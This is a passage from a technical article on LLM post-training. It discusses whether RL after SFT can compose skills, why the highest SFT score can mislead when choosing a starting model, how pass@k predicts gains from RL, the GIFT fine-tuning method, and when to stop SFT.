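RL could also create a new strategy by joining skills that SFT taught one at a time. Researchers disagree about how well this works.

*Select and Improve* tested this with chains of three to five problems, in which each answer feeds into the next problem. When the SFT traces included chains of two, RL greatly improved performance on the longer chains. When they included only single problems, RL brought no improvement, although the model could solve each problem separately. A model that never links the problems almost never solves a chain, so its groups of sampled answers probably contained too few correct ones for RL to reinforce.

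Other results are more encouraging. The survey describes experiments on artificial tasks in which RL generalised to unfamiliar problems if SFT had taught basic skills separately, but not if SFT had used complete reasoning traces. After RL, the remaining mistakes were more often in the basic skills, which would be expected if RL had taught the model to organise them. *Select and Improve* acknowledges that its result is in tension with one of these studies.

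*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) found that RL alone can extend the ways a model combines steps in Countdown. The paper represents each solution as a tree whose branches are smaller calculations. The trained models solved puzzles with more numbers than they had practised on and used tree shapes they had not seen before. They learned balanced shapes such as (a + b) × (c − d) before deeply nested ones, and stayed weak on shapes that nest to the right, such as a − (b × (c + d)). Combining calculations is easier to discover in Countdown than in a chain of separate problems, because every attempt at a puzzle already combines several.

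Competition-style mathematics looks harder. In *OMEGA* (2025), RL produced strong gains on individual skills, often reaching more than 69% accuracy, but the gains didn't reliably carry over to problems that required combining two skills. They carried over best when the skills were closely related. Accuracy stayed near zero in most settings on problems that required a different kind of strategy from the training problems.

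The group calculation explains part of this disagreement. If a model has two skills and links them in 5% of its attempts at a task, about a third of groups of eight attempts can contain a success. If it links them in 0.1% of attempts, fewer than 1% of groups can. A few examples in the SFT data that link the two skills could raise the rate from 0.1% to 5%.

### Why the best SFT score can mislead

Developers who plan to apply RL often choose the SFT version that scores highest. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues tested this practice in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) by training hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, using more than a million GPU hours. Among versions of Llama3-8B-Instruct, the score after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in the score after RL.

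Higher scores after SFT did not always lead to higher scores after RL. Repeating the same traces was one cause. A 12B Mistral model kept improving through four passes of SFT, but its score after RL stopped improving beyond two passes. For Qwen3-4B-Base, SFT substantially raised the score before RL but lowered the score after RL. Training only on short traces was another cause. It brought quick gains from SFT but a lower final score than training on a random selection of traces.

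Pass@k predicted how models would rank after RL much better than pass@1 did. Kang and colleagues ranked SFT versions by their pass@64 and compared this with their ranking after RL, using a measure on which 1 is perfect agreement. When the versions differed in their training data, the agreement was 0.94 for Llama and 0.98 for Mistral, against 0.69 and 0.70 for pass@1. This makes sense if RL mostly turns solutions that a model finds in many attempts into solutions that it finds in one. Dang and colleagues had found that repeated SFT can raise pass@1 while pass@k falls, so extra passes can leave fewer solutions for RL to build on.

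Liu and colleagues found that stronger SFT models stay ahead after RL, which is compatible with Kang and colleagues' finding. Liu and colleagues' stronger models had learned from more problems and more solutions to each, which can raise both pass@1 and pass@k. The misleading scores that Kang and colleagues reported came from repetition and short traces, which can raise pass@1 without raising pass@k.

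Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *GIFT*, tried to protect the alternatives during SFT. Instead of aiming for a probability of 1 for the trace's token, GIFT starts from the base model's probabilities, multiplies that of the trace's token by e^β and rescales the total to one. If the base model gives the token a probability p, the target is

p·e^β / (p·e^β + 1 − p).

The other tokens keep their relative probabilities, and a very large β gives ordinary SFT. Zhao and colleagues used 10,000 DeepSeek-R1 traces for SFT and another 10,000 problems for GRPO. The scores before RL are averages over four mathematics tests, and the final scores are pass@1 averages over six tests of mathematics and code.

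| Model | Training before RL | Pass@1 before RL | Pass@8 before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | SFT | 46.6 | 58.0 | 55.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GIFT | 46.1 | 63.2 | 59.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT | 27.8 | 44.3 | 34.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GIFT | 27.6 | 44.9 | 39.1 |

In both models, ordinary SFT was slightly ahead on pass@1 before RL and clearly behind after it. Its disadvantage was already visible in pass@8 before RL for Qwen but not for Llama, so pass@k at such a small k doesn't reliably predict which method will do better after RL.

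The explanation for GIFT's success is less convincing than the scores. Zhao and colleagues set β to 20 for Qwen, which multiplies the trace token's probability by almost 500 million before rescaling. Even a token with a base probability of one in a million gets a target of 99.8%. This is almost the same target as in ordinary SFT, so it is hard to see how it could preserve many alternatives. For Llama, they set β to 10, which gives a token with a base probability of one in 10,000 a target of 69%. That could make a real difference.

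### When to stop fine-tuning

These results suggest deciding when to stop SFT by how much RL is likely to improve the model afterward. A developer could save several versions during SFT, measure pass@64 on problems like those planned for RL, and start RL from the version with the highest value. If the versions were trained on the same dataset, the developer could instead compare their loss on traces kept out of training, which takes less compute. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, a sharp rise in this loss went with smaller gains from RL, even while pass@1 was still improving.

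Stopping SFT after one pass over the traces is often too early. With the same amount of training, Kang and colleagues usually got better results from two passes over half the traces than from one pass over all of them, both before and after RL. Liu and colleagues' SFT scores improved until the fifth or sixth pass, but they didn't test whether the extra passes also improved results after RL. The harm from too many passes may be hard to undo. In work described by the survey, RL recovered some of the performance on unfamiliar tasks that models had lost during SFT, but not all of it once a model had badly overfitted.

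A starting model's score can fall early in RL and recover later, so an early drop isn't a reason to reject the model. Liu and colleagues began RL with a limit of 8,000 tokens per solution, which cut AIME 2025 accuracy from 48.4% to 44.6%. After the next stage, with a limit of 16,000 tokens, the model reached 56.7%, compared with 51.8% for a model that skipped the 8,000-token stage.

### When each account applies

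The right account depends on why the model fails before RL. If the model can already do the reasoning but doesn't present, check or finish it properly, a small amount of SFT on the form of the reasoning can be enough, and errors in the traces hardly matter. GSM8K is a clear case, and Countdown is similar, except that the form has to include searching.

Some models can improve through RL without SFT. In Wang, Wang and colleagues' *ACLArena* (2026), RL alone raised a base model's accuracy on AIME 2026 from 6.5% to 25.8%. For tasks that involved search tools and online shopping, the researchers applied SFT first because the base model hadn't learned the format for using the tools.

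The selection account fits better when a problem needs a strategy or fact that the model almost never produces. The backward method for inversions is one example. In another, from *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025), models had to navigate artificial screens with randomly named icons. The models learned the links between screens through SFT, and RL then raised their accuracy on unfamiliar layouts from 55.5% to 63.1%.

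Distillation for hard mathematics probably involves both. A test could train two students from the same base model, one on a few form-only traces and the other on a large set of a strong teacher's traces, then give both the same long run of RL on hard problems. If the form-only student eventually matched the other at 1,000 attempts per problem, including on problems the base model had never solved, the teacher's traces would only have provided sooner what RL could find by itself. If a gap remained however long RL continued, the traces would have supplied strategies that RL couldn't replace.
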